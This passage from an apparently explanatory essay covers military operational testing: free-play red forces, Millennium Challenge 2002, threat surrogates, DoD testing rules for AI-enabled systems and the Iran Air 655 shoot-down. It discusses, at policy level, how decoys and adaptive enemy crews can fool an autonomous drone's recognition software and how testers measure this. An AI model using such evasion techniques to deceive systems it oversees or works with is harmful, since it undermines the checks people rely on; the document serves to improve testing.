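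The reply shows that testers should not give the red force perfect camouflage, but not that they can leave deception out. A cheap trick can be worth using even if it fails most of the time. Suppose a decoy costs $5,000 to buy, haul and inflate, and draws a $100,000 missile one time in ten. On average, the enemy spends $5,000 to waste $10,000 worth of missile, and may also save a launcher. Against a $3,000 drone, the same decoy is not worth its cost unless that drone was the only one available to attack a real target at the time.

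## Live trials with free-play and scripted opponents

Soldiers can play an enemy crew that warms up a dummy launcher, watches whether shells arrive and then tries something else, which is hard to simulate in software. In a force-on-force trial, a blue unit with the new equipment fights a red unit over real ground without live ammunition. A free-play trial is closer to war than a scripted one, but its results are harder to interpret because no two battles go the same way.

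### How a force-on-force trial runs

The National Academies' *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle* describes the Army's 2002 plan for testing the Stryker, a family of wheeled armored vehicles. The planners scheduled raids, perimeter defenses and security operations over nine-day periods, and decided in advance where and when each would begin and what would end it. Neutral officers played the brigade headquarters, and one of the battalion's three companies existed only in simulation. Expert observers followed each platoon and graded its work from 1 to 8. A safety officer could stop play at any time.

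In many such trials, weapons fire a laser pulse in place of a round, and detectors on soldiers and vehicles register it. A computer calculates the probability of a kill from the weapon and the range, uses a random draw to decide the outcome, and signals the target to drop out or fight on. For artillery, when a drone's operator approves a target nomination, the control team calculates where the shells would land and tells the launcher crews which launchers they have lost.

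Armies often repeat the missions with the equipment they already own, since the new equipment's score alone doesn't show whether it is better. The U.S. Army used the older model in 15 of the 30 force-on-force trials of the Apache Longbow helicopter, according to the National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*.

Free play makes design of experiments difficult because testers can't count on repeating each combination of conditions in random order. If the red commander moves launchers only at night, testers get no daytime runs against moving launchers. CHANCE's *Informing the Warfighter* lists free play among older approaches to operational testing and describes it as avoiding control over test conditions. Pentagon guidance in 2010 pushed testers toward design of experiments instead.

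### Sixteen runs with a scout vehicle

In *Merging Operational Realism with DOE Methods in Operational Testing* (2012), Dunn and Fowler of the Army Evaluation Center described how the center could reconcile realistic testing with design of experiments (DOE). Their example was a Stryker for scouts with a stronger hull and a gun that the crew could fire from inside. The vehicle's long-range sensor had moved from the roof to storage inside, so the scouts had to carry it out and set it up. The Army wanted to know whether a section with two of these vehicles could still do its job.

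Dunn and Fowler chose three missions: guarding an area, reconnoitering a route, and screening, which means watching for an approaching enemy. The scouts would do each by day and by night, with and without setting up the sensor. That makes 12 combinations, which they covered in 16 runs:

| Mission | Day, sensor set up | Day, sensor not set up | Night, sensor set up | Night, sensor not set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
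| Area security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Route reconnaissance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Screen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expert ratings and a survey of the scouts would measure success. Dunn and Fowler calculated a power of at least 91 percent, which is the chance that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. They used a significance level of 0.1, meaning that the testers accept a 10 percent risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, meaning that the difference is as large as the ordinary scatter between runs.

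The 91 percent figure is consistent with a convention in which a ratio of 1 puts each setting one standard deviation above or below the overall average, so day and night differ by two standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of scatter, is 1 point for the ratings. If scouts average 6 by day and 4 by night, the test will almost certainly detect the difference. If they average 6 and 5, it will miss the difference about half the time. With 12 combinations to estimate, 16 runs leave little data for measuring the scatter.

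In this design, the blue unit has free play. Its scouts plan their own missions and respond to events as they see fit. Dunn and Fowler describe the red force as a "challenging enabler, not competitor." The test team writes the encounters, decides when each should happen and directs red to carry it out. The white cell, playing the scouts' headquarters, sends orders and intelligence reports that steer them toward the tasks on the list. Once an encounter begins, red fights hard but stays within the encounter's limits.

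This suits a modified vehicle, where the Army mostly wants to know whether scouts can do particular jobs with it. It suits the reconnaissance drone less well, because the 91 percent applies to the mission, the light and the sensor, but not to the enemy's tactics. The test could therefore have excellent power and still not show how the drone performs against crews who have worked out how it searches.

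### Combining control with freedom

A test team can control the conditions of a mission and leave the actions to the players. Dunn and Fowler do this for the blue force, and a drone test could do it for the red force as well. To get a night run, for example, the control team might order the red company to move six launchers across a valley before dawn, with ten decoys, and let its commander decide how.

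When a schedule fixes the conditions of each run, Red can't choose when to fight. An enemy who fires only in fog will do better than the results suggest if half the runs were in clear weather. Reweighting the results can correct this if somebody knows how often the enemy would choose fog. The National Academies' *Statistical Design*, another chapter of the Stryker review, recommends reweighting for a different reason. The Army had allotted runs in proportion to expected use, so many went to low-intensity missions where Stryker would probably make little difference. The chapter suggests putting more runs where the comparison would be informative, then reweighting the results to calculate the overall average.

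Dunn and Fowler also nest small experiments inside the large one. During a mission, the scouts may set up an observation post or pass a target from the sensor to the vehicle's gun. Each task has its own table of conditions. The observation post has 16 runs and a statistical power of 98 percent, while the target handover has eight runs and 78 percent. This lets testers answer several questions with one trial, though Dunn and Fowler note that the smaller experiments require more control over the red force and the headquarters. For eight handovers, the red force has to appear in the right place eight times. Tasks within one mission share the same weather, crew and mood, so they provide less independent evidence than separate missions.

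When free play leaves a planned combination of conditions untested, the team can add runs at the end. But by then everyone has had the most practice, so the added runs differ from the rest in more than their planned conditions. They may also be unrealistic, depending on why the combination was missing. If scouts never set up the sensor at night because doing so would have gotten them killed, ordering them to do it on the last day measures something they would avoid in war.

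#### Recording what red did

Testers can let red play freely, record its choices and use them in the analysis as a covariate, a variable that they measure but do not control. Suppose the army compares its old drone with a new one, and red crews hide under nets more often against the new drone because it has cost them more launchers. These are invented detection rates:

| | Launchers in the open | Launchers under nets | Share under nets | Overall |
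|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drone | 70% | 40% | 25% | 62.5% |
| New drone | 90% | 50% | 75% | 60% |

The old drone has the better overall score, although the new one does better both in the open and under nets. Comparing the drones separately in each condition shows this, but it also removes the effect of the enemy's response, which the test was meant to measure. A report should give both the separate comparisons, which show which drone detects launchers better under the same conditions, and the overall score, which shows what share of launchers each drone finds when crews react to it. The overall score doesn't count the further benefit if crews under nets fire fewer rockets.

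Adjusting for covariates also can't make up for missing data. If red never uses nets against the old drone, testers can't compare how the two drones handle nets. Testers have to decide what to record before the trial, so a trick nobody anticipated may not appear in the data.

#### Allowing for good and bad days

Some variation has nothing to do with tactics. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, which summarizes work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, uses the example of a drone whose radar reports the positions of ships. The requirement is an average error below 250 meters. The error depends mainly on distance, but sea and air conditions make some days better than others. A mixed-effects model separates the two:

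error = a + b × distance + (effect of that day) + (leftover scatter).

The model treats the six test days as a sample of all the days on which the radar might work, and estimates how much days vary. Suppose, for illustration, that the team takes ten measurements a day for six days, with a standard deviation of 40 meters between days and 60 meters within a day. Treating all 60 measurements as independent gives the average a standard error of about 9 meters. The correct figure is about 18 meters, because the sample includes only six days. Comparisons within a day, such as near ships against far ones, become more precise because the day's effect cancels out.

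The same method could treat each red company as a group, since some fight better than others. But one company gives no information about how much red companies differ, and two give very little, so a model can't make up for testing against only one red commander.

#### Scripting what people discover

*A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Army's Maneuver Battle Lab has people develop tactics and software repeat them. Soldiers play both sides in the OneSAF simulation and improve their plans over several battles. Operators turn the final plans into a script, the soldiers watch it run and correct it, and the computer then repeats it at least 30 times.

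In a 2020 experiment on mortars, the lab ran each version of the weapon eight times with people and 30 times from the script. Engagement range differed significantly between an automated mortar and one that also fired a precision round in the scripted battles, but not in the human ones. Willis and colleagues conclude that human runs alone could have led to a wrong finding.

That may be right about the mortar round, whose range depends largely on physics. But the 30 repetitions differ only in the simulation's random draws, such as whether a shot hits. They measure one pair of plans very precisely but don't show how results vary between commanders, so a second team of soldiers might have closed the gap or widened it. When a sponsor asked about a third new rifle, the lab also saved a lot of time and money by adding it to an existing scenario and modifying the script. But unless people play red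 again, the enemy's tactics in such a rerun still come from players who faced other rifles.

### When the players learn

Willis and colleagues developed this method partly because their players kept learning. In a 2012 experiment on a weapon sight that found targets faster, soldiers fought 52 simulated battles that counted as data. The red players began moving more slowly to be harder for blue to spot. Both sides kept adjusting, and the staff made six changes to the simulation, including to the height of windowsills. The analysts then struggled to tell what had caused the results. Red's slower movement complicated the comparison, but it was also a useful finding about the sight, because a real enemy might do the same.

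Learning distorts a comparison more when testers try one system after another. The Stryker plan had a light infantry force go through 42 missions over 27 days, then a Stryker force repeat them over another 27. The same soldiers would play the enemy in both halves. By the second half they would know the ground and the scenarios, so the Stryker force would face a better enemy than the light infantry had. Leaves and temperature would also change over those weeks. Time is therefore confounded with the system, meaning that the data can't separate their effects.

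Suppose a red company gets better at hiding from drones, so the detection rate falls by 1 percentage point a day. An army flies its old drone on days 1 to 9 and its new one on days 10 to 18. If the drones are equally good, the new one will score 9 points lower, because its average test day comes nine days later. If the army alternates the drones day by day, the gap shrinks to 1 point.

The National Academies reviewers proposed alternating teams between the two systems from one mission to the next, or using four separate groups of players, with one blue force and one red force for each system. If teams alternate, a trick red learns against one system may help it against the other. With separate groups, one red company may be better than the other, though the reviewers thought this would probably matter less than learning. They acknowledged either change might be very difficult so late in the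 planning.

Learning during a trial matters more when the system under test is autonomous, because only the red force improves. When both sides are human, both adapt, since a scout who loses a comrade on a ridge will avoid it the next day. A drone's software repeats the same search pattern until an engineer changes it, and testers usually want it unchanged so that every run measures the same product. A red company can probe the software by parking a warm truck in a field, then a cold one, and seeing which draws a strike.

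As the red company learns how the drone behaves, the trial's results drift. Averaging the results would hide this drift, which would be much larger against an enemy with a year to learn. Testers could measure it by using a fresh red company for some missions and an experienced one for others, on the same days and ground. If the drone finds 80 percent of the fresh company's launchers and 50 percent of the experienced company's, the gap is a first estimate of what the enemy gains from studying the drone. Giving a third company recordings of earlier flights would show how much an enemy could learn from a captured drone. These comparisons require more soldiers, which tests are usually short of.

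### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over free play concerns an experiment that the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. It combined live and simulated forces, and more than 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. The scenario was set in and around the Persian Gulf in 2007, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red forces.

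Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. The journalist Nate Jones had requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, the research group that published it (2024). Van Riper knew that blue could intercept radio and phone calls, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lights. On July 26 about two thirds of the aircraft he needed for an attack rehearsed it over land, and blue did not react. Blue had already demanded that he comply with a list of conditions by the next morning. As a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf, he struck first, with missiles from the air, the sea and the land.

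Nate Jones reports in the Washington Post that the attack sank 19 ships in ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. PBS reports 16. The control group ruled that only four had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group worked backward from the minimum number of ships that blue needed to continue. A simulation error had also kept blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when a retired Navy officer rescored the battle without any hits from the aircraft-launched missiles, blue lost only one fewer ship.

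The organizers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. From July 29, the exercise director sent orders to the red force through another officer, bypassing Van Riper. Control staff told red to switch on its air-defense radars so that blue could destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. When blue lacked the strength to take four islands, the staff scripted a surrender on two. Blue couldn't find red's commander in the simulation, so the staff supplied his location every day until his planned death on August 9.

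Van Riper concluded that the result was preordained from July 31 at the latest, and that the event could count only as a training exercise. In its final report, the command called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date." General Kernan, who led the command, said the military would use the lessons to shape future forces (Gilmore 2002, *Millennium Challenge Part Of 'Transformation Journey,' General Says*).

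The organizers had practical reasons for refloating the fleet. The live troops' part was scheduled for fixed dates, and according to a control message of July 29, blue was "up against a real world event" that drove the simulations. Leaving the fleet sunk would have wasted the training of thousands of people. Van Riper was also a party to the dispute, and he described his evaluations as subjective. One successful strike doesn't show how often such a strike would work.

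Refloating the ships was therefore reasonable. The organizers' mistake was to script red's moves afterwards and still present the event as a realistic assessment of the concept. A commander who knows where the enemy will be each day learns nothing about whether his sensors could have found them. The organizers could have recorded the first battle as a valid result, restarted with blue forewarned and let Van Riper try again. That would have given them two battles against a thinking enemy, and they could have scripted a separate exercise for the troops whose dates were fixed.

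### What a live trial can and cannot show

Live trials are good at showing that something is possible. When a red crew hides a real truck from a real drone, the result can't be due to a flaw in a simulator. The eight Marines who reached DARPA's robot showed in a day that its detector had a serious weakness. As with simulated opponents that learn, the evidence is weaker when nobody beats the system.

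Most trials are also too small to estimate how often an outcome occurs. Harkrider and Yeakel, in *Anti Armor Advanced Technology Demonstration (A2ATD) Experiment 1*, compared simulator results with two live battles from the Army's trials of the M1A2 tank at Fort Hood in 1993 and 1994. The Army had fought each battle only once, so they could check only whether its outcome fell within the range that the simulators produced. When crews refought the defensive battle in simulators, blue took heavy losses and its commander changed his tactics in later runs, which the single live battle had not allowed.

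The strength of a trial's evidence about casualties depends more on the number of missions than on the number of soldiers. The Army argued that its Stryker trials could probably distinguish a casualty rate of 13 percent from one of 10 percent, because thousands of soldiers would be at risk. The National Academies reviewers objected that casualties are not independent. A platoon that walks into an ambush may lose ten people to one mistake. For rare errors, such as nominating a farmer as a target, a few dozen missions without a mistake leave a great deal of doubt about the error rate.

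Safety rules also change the fighting. At Fort Hood, a protective filter made the tanks' laser range finders inaccurate beyond 1,000 meters, so crews estimated distances by eye, and some opened fire from unrealistically far away. When the laser system that scored hits gave no response, crews tended to move on to another target instead of firing again as they normally would. In a drone trial, requiring launcher crews to use headlights at night could make them much easier to find, and keeping the drone away from people could remove the hardest images from the test.

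The red force usually comes from the same army as the blue force. Its soldiers know blue's habits better than most enemies would, and they may guess how blue's engineers think. They know less about the enemy's habits, and they don't risk death by staying in the open. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, so testers can't simply correct for them. Intelligence analysts may certify that red's trucks give off the right amount of heat, but the crews learned to drive, hide and take orders in the same army as blue.

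Little has been published about the results of free play against autonomous systems. DARPA did not announce who won the X-62A's dogfights, and it must approve what its SABER contractors publish. The only opposition in the Alaska drone trial was simulated jamming. A smaller experiment would help fill the gap. Testers would fly one drone, without changing it, against the same red company for a month, let the company do whatever it liked within the safety rules, and publish the detection rate for each day.

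## Intelligence-validated threats and what the records certify

Before a truck can represent an enemy launcher in an American operational test, analysts have to compare it with the real launcher. They can compare heat, speed and radio signals fairly well. The published records contain far less about how crews use the launcher, and very little about how crews use deception.

### From the intelligence report to the test plan

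The process starts with a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, in which an intelligence center describes the threats that one American weapon program is expected to face now and in later years. Testers use the report to plan operational and live-fire tests, and it influences which surrogates the Pentagon develops.

Planners then choose how to represent each threat. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. Its guidance *Threat Representation*, which still refers to the VOLT's predecessor, sets an order of preference for tests of space systems. Testers should use the enemy's actual equipment if they can get it, then a realistic surrogate, then an accredited computer model. As a last resort, they may use "white cards," where the control team simply tells the players that an attack has happened.

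Each armed service has to validate its surrogates well before the test by comparing their attributes with those of the real threat. The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), which DOT&E runs jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency, oversees this work and assesses how far a surrogate may differ from the real weapon. DOT&E then approves the surrogate by approving the test plan. Planners are supposed to list any serious limitations that come from poor threat representation, so a test can go ahead with an imperfect surrogate if the plan states its limitations.

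### The Coyote

The GQM-163A Coyote is an unmanned target that skims the sea at supersonic speed so that ship crews can practice against something like a supersonic anti-ship missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aerial Targets* (2024), the Navy awarded the contract in July 2000, the target first flew in 2003, and developmental flights ended in 2005. By 2022 the manufacturer had delivered 145.

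The Coyote resembles some enemy missiles in speed and height. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2024, a chapter of its annual report, and the DOT&E chapter for fiscal 2025 describe where the resemblance ends:

| What some real missiles do | What the Navy's targets do |
|---|---|
| Skim the sea at supersonic speed | The Coyote does this |
| Dodge on the way in | The Coyote cannot fly realistic evasive maneuvers |
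| Dive steeply at the ship | The Coyote cannot fly the most aggressive dives |
| Come from far away | The Coyote's range is too short to test some Navy missiles |
| Jam the ship's radar | The Coyote needs better jamming equipment, and the Navy is adding some |
| Cruise below the speed of sound, then accelerate past it | The Navy still needs a target that does this |

However many Coyotes a ship shoots down, it has shown only that it can stop a fast, low missile that doesn't dodge like a real one. DOT&E wrote in the fiscal 2024 chapter that these gaps limit its assessments of missile defenses. In early 2024 the Navy announced a contract to study whether the Coyote could perform better, and the fiscal 2025 chapter reports that the Navy was still investigating.

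The Coyote also can't fly straight at a crewed ship because range safety rules forbid it, so the Navy tests close-in defense with a retired destroyer that it steers by remote control. That ship is nearing the end of its service life, and the Navy has to replace it.

Targets that stand in for enemy aircraft have also fallen behind. The Air Force's full-size target, the QF-16, is a converted F-16 that imitates fourth-generation fighters. According to the Congressional Research Service, no fifth-generation fighters appear to be available for conversion. In 2024 DOT&E was leading one program to build a fifth-generation target while the Air Force considered another with somewhat different requirements. The fiscal 2024 chapter listed a need for full-size surrogates of fourth- and fifth-generation fighters, and a year later the list also included the sixth generation.

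### Radars that react

A surrogate radar is harder to validate than a missile target because a real radar reacts to what it receives. If an American aircraft sends false echoes to an enemy missile battery, the radar may detect them, change its signal and discard them. An open-loop emulator only transmits the enemy radar's signal, which is enough to test whether the aircraft's warning receiver recognizes it. It can't show whether the jamming works, because it has no tracking system. A closed-loop emulator also processes the returning signal and tries to track the aircraft.

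In fiscal 2024 DOT&E reported that most radar emulators on ranges and in laboratories copied the emitted signal but not the processing behind it. The fiscal 2025 chapter does not repeat that finding, though DOT&E still asks for emulators that testers can reprogram quickly. Some of the change probably reflects real progress, since TETRA was completing closed-loop models at the time.

An open-loop emulator, like a scripted red force, does not react to the system being tested. Engineers can fix the emulator if an intelligence agency obtains the foreign radar, because they can take the radar apart and find the rules by which it reacts. They cannot use this method to learn how a launcher crew would react.

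### The fiscal 2025 record

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* reports that the activity supported 14 validation efforts by the services in fiscal 2025, including work for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. That year it also finished ten radio-frequency threat models, ten infrared or electro-optical ones, and more than 50 closed-loop models that can take part in electronic warfare. DOT&E and TETRA delivered 30 emulator systems to test sites, and TETRA listed the 50 foreign systems that testers most wanted to acquire in fiscal 2026.

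TETRA's database describes about 3,380 threats and more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment. These totals don't show what share of threats have surrogates, because one missile may have five models while another has none, and the 2,000 includes captured equipment as well as imitations. DOT&E also doesn't say how many of the 14 efforts found a surrogate inadequate, or how large the differences were. The figures measure activity and provide little evidence of how closely the average test resembles a war.

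Both annual chapters report that the intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for operational tests of recent shipboard electronic-warfare programs. Both also report that adversaries develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, high-fidelity models of them.

TETRA has started work on threats that use AI. It researched 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports on topics such as models of enemy systems, adaptive test environments and measures of performance. It then combined the results in a compendium for testers and intelligence analysts. DOT&E says that TETRA continued to develop AI-driven threat models, but does not report that any of them passed validation.

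A model of a jammer that learns will be difficult to validate. An ordinary emulator is accurate if it responds to a given signal as the real radar does. A jammer that learns may respond differently to the same signal because of what it has encountered before, so testers would need to compare how the model and the real jammer learn, with little or no access to the real jammer's software.

One item directly concerns an autonomous vehicle, the Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, which the Army is preparing to test. The vehicle uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A Pentagon center identified a way to imitate enemy lasers that would degrade that sensor. Testers can measure the laser's power and the vehicle's loss of range. It is harder to know where an enemy would place the laser, or whether they would wait until the vehicle entered a narrow street.

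### Threats that ranges cannot show

Some threats can't appear on a range because they are too numerous or complicated to reproduce, or because their details are secret. The Navy and the Air Force want to use the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulated battlefield, for these cases. They are exploring how to add more weapon systems to it so that they can test and train against a modern air defense. They aim to simulate the first night of a war with an opponent of roughly equal strength.

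In fiscal 2024 DOT&E found gaps in how the simulation represented surface-to-air, air-to-air and naval threats, both current and future. The services had set up a joint body to close them, but it faced technical, financial and management obstacles. In the fiscal 2025 chapter, DOT&E still asks for more aircraft, emitters and weapons on both sides, and for cyberattacks on the blue force.

The simulation also depends on data from the ranges it is meant to supplement. The services collect these data with Open-Air Battle Shaping, a system of instruments that links real aircraft and ground threats to modeled weapons and removes players from the exercise when they are "killed." DOT&E calls the data essential to the simulation's fidelity. They can confirm that a simulated American fighter turns and detects like a real one, but not that a simulated enemy missile battery behaves like the real one if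 no range has ever reproduced it. That part of the simulation has to rely on intelligence.

DOT&E has asked for a similar credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, one that can run their actual software and hardware. It would be useful to the drone's developers, but it would have the same limits as the scripted tests if its simulated launchers had accurate heat signatures but crews that did not improvise.

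### How far anyone certifies tactics

The process formally includes tactics, but nearly everything that TETRA reports having validated is a signal, a sensor, a missile or a model of one. *Threat Representation* says that tests must adequately represent "threat systems, tactics, and overall capabilities," and TETRA evaluates adversaries' tactics and concepts of operations. The Pentagon also asks for "operational" as well as technical comparisons. However, TETRA's published record contains nothing like a certificate that a red company hides its launchers as the enemy would.

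In fiscal 2024, the test office asked for movable vehicle shells with realistic reflectivity, coatings and camouflage netting. In fiscal 2025, it asked for "camouflage, concealment, and decoy items typical of those employed by threat operators." Adding decoys is an improvement, because a test without them can't measure how often the drone mistakes one for a launcher. But giving a decoy the right shape and heat doesn't determine how the crew uses it. The red force commander decides whether the crew leaves it in plain sight beside a hidden launcher or moves it after nobody shoots at it.

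Submarines release devices to confuse incoming torpedoes. According to the fiscal 2024 chapter, the Navy tested its torpedoes against American devices that work differently from foreign ones. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E also asked for more aerial targets that respond to soft-kill defenses, which deceive or jam a missile without hitting it. Tests cannot show whether a ship's decoys work if the target does not respond to them.

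Two parts of the Pentagon's testing come closer to certifying behavior. For space systems, *Threat Representation* recommends an opposing commander who plans the attack as a whole, following a concept of operations typical of the adversary. For cyber tests, TETRA's analysts study current attacks and pass on the methods, as they did for a test of the Patriot air-defense network. Cyber testers have an advantage because foreign hackers attack every day. Launcher crews hide from American drones only in a war, so analysts studying their behavior have to rely on exercises, doctrine and other countries' wars.

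Tactics probably cannot be validated the way a radar signal can, because there is no single correct answer to compare them with. But planners already have to list serious limitations in how they represent the threat. In the test plan, they could also record what the red force was allowed to do, what evidence suggests the enemy does it, and which plausible tactics the test left out.

### The rules for autonomous systems

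The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled systems took effect on December 9, 2024. It defines evasion as the deliberate deception of an AI system, which is broad enough to cover a decoy such as an inflatable launcher with a stove inside. The manual requires live-fire tests to include evasion, data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from), interrogation (questioning a system to get information from it) and extraction.

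The manual's rules for operational testing are looser. They give robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of something to measure, and list performance under adversarial attack as something testing "may include." American law requires live-fire testing only for certain systems and munitions, and the reconnaissance drone, being unarmed, may not be one of them. If it isn't, its testers could follow the manual without ever trying to fool it.

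The manual also excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI," and says that the Pentagon will update it when test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples. That covers the drone's recognition software but wouldn't cover a search pattern that the drone had learned by trial and error, or a language model that ranked targets for the operator. The exclusion is also inconsistent, since the manual tells planners to allow for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault in generated content.

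The manual's instruction to validate simulations for system performance and "environmental considerations" is ambiguous. On a generous reading, the environment includes the enemy, since the manual elsewhere uses the phrase "rapidly changing threat environment." But a team short of time could satisfy the wording by checking only terrain, weather and the drone's camera.

The manual deals better with what happens after fielding. It requires testers to say which measures they will check again as the threat changes. It also says that testing "may include" making the independent test data more comprehensive over time. An army that did this could add pictures of new decoys to its tests each time the enemy changed its decoys.

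The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing goes further on the enemy. It recommends repeated adversarial testing, in which simulated forces and AI probe a system for weaknesses, and red teams that continue to attack the system after fielding. It warns that small, clever changes to inputs can easily deceive machine learning, and that few proven techniques exist for testing this. It also says that assumptions about adversary behavior "may not fully represent real-world threats." Its advice on adversarial testing refers readers to only one technical paper, published in 2018, on autonomous vehicles. The guidebook states that it is not a directive, so program managers do not have to follow it.

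Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is binding. The guidebook summarizes it as current policy, so it was in force at least until September 2025. The manual's standing is less clear. The guidebook's policy chapter has no entry for it, but that chapter is mainly for developmental testers.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of unexpected behavior. It also requires monitoring after fielding to identify when a change in the system or its surroundings makes new tests necessary.

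The drone is neither kind of weapon, because it is unarmed and an operator approves each strike. The guidebook still recommends applying the directive's principles to such systems. If the army later armed the drone and let it attack without approval, the directive would apply in full. The testing requirements that the guidebook quotes do not specifically address decoys or an enemy who adapts, so the officials who judge the tests would decide what "realistic" means.

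### The test office after May 2025

DOT&E is responsible for much of that judgment. Under the directive, it decides what data to collect after the first operational test and which changes need retesting. Under the 2024 manual, it can approve exceptions for programs on its oversight list. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

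On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he cited an internal review, which had found functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency," and expected savings of $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30.

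GAO, which audits for Congress, examined the result in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. Staff members told GAO that they now oversaw more programs, including some in fields they did not know well. GAO noted gaps in electronic warfare, the field in which TETRA is modeling its first AI-driven threats. The stoppage of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight." DOT&E planned to study what expertise the wider testing workforce had lost.

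The office's oversight list also shrank by around 90 programs, though accounts of the totals conflict. A letter from two Democrats in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), reports a drop from 265 programs to 173. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, and POGO counts 99 programs that left the list. Some left because the Pentagon canceled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight.

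Oversight is especially limited for programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets the services field weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff told the auditors they feared the services could use the pathway to avoid some tests. A cheap drone that an army wants quickly is a likely candidate for this pathway.

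The office's main contribution is to object when the threat in a test plan is too easy, which takes people who know the threat. With 30 civilian positions, it can do this less often and less expertly, and the savings from the cuts would have to be weighed against weapons that reach troops with unrecorded faults. Hegseth may be right that some of the office's work was redundant. The cuts also did not cause the shortage of realistic targets. The Coyote could not dodge before May 2025 either, and a larger staff in Washington would not have changed that.

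The public may also hear about fewer of those faults. In August 2026 DOT&E pulled its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said the removal would strengthen operational security. That reason has some merit, since a list of missiles that the Navy can't imitate could be useful to whoever builds them. But Congress requires an annual unclassified report, and the office had released the fiscal 2025 edition as recently as March. The links were gone, but the files stayed on the Pentagon's website until at least August 17, and POGO posted copies.

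## Air-defense shoot-downs and the aircraft missing from test scenarios

When a warship fires at a surrogate for a hostile missile, the test shows whether the ship can hit it. In a war the crew must also avoid hitting airliners and friendly jets, which crews have repeatedly failed to do. Governments reconstructed some of these shoot-downs from radar recordings, radio traffic and interviews, and their reports are probably the best evidence of what test scenarios leave out.

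### How an air-defense system classifies a track

A track is an air-defense system's running record of one object in the air, which software builds from successive radar returns. It gives the object's position, altitude, speed and heading, and shows whether the object is climbing, diving or flying toward the place the system defends. A ballistic missile falls fast and steeply, while many anti-ship missiles fly low toward a ship. An airliner is easy to recognize at cruising height, but near an airport it may fly at the height and speed of a military jet.

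The system can also query the aircraft by radio, using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. This sends a coded signal, and the aircraft's transponder automatically sends a coded reply. Airliners reply with the four-digit codes that civil air traffic control uses. Military aircraft can also reply in encrypted modes that an enemy cannot easily copy. A correct encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes.

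Flight plans provide another clue. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) explains that an airspace control plan normally defines how aircraft enter and leave the battle area, and an air tasking order lists who is flying and why. Civil flights have air corridors and timetables. Link 16, a military radio network, lets aircraft and ships share their positions.

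Software or an operator combines these clues into a label such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. A simple hypothetical rule might label an aircraft hostile if it flies toward the ship at more than 300 knots, outside any corridor, without a valid IFF reply. A friendly jet with a broken transponder could meet all these conditions if it left the corridor to take a shorter route home.

Depending on the system's mode, an operator chooses the target or approves one that the software recommends, or the software fires unless somebody stops it. Automatic modes exist because a supersonic sea-skimming missile can reach a ship less than a minute after appearing over the horizon.

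### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

In the Navy's investigation, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's statements with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil corridor and transmitting a civil transponder code.

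The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military IFF reply, which may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas because his equipment was still set to query that area. Other sailors reported that the airliner was descending and gaining speed. Another looked for the flight in airline timetables and missed it. The captain approved the launch, and the ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

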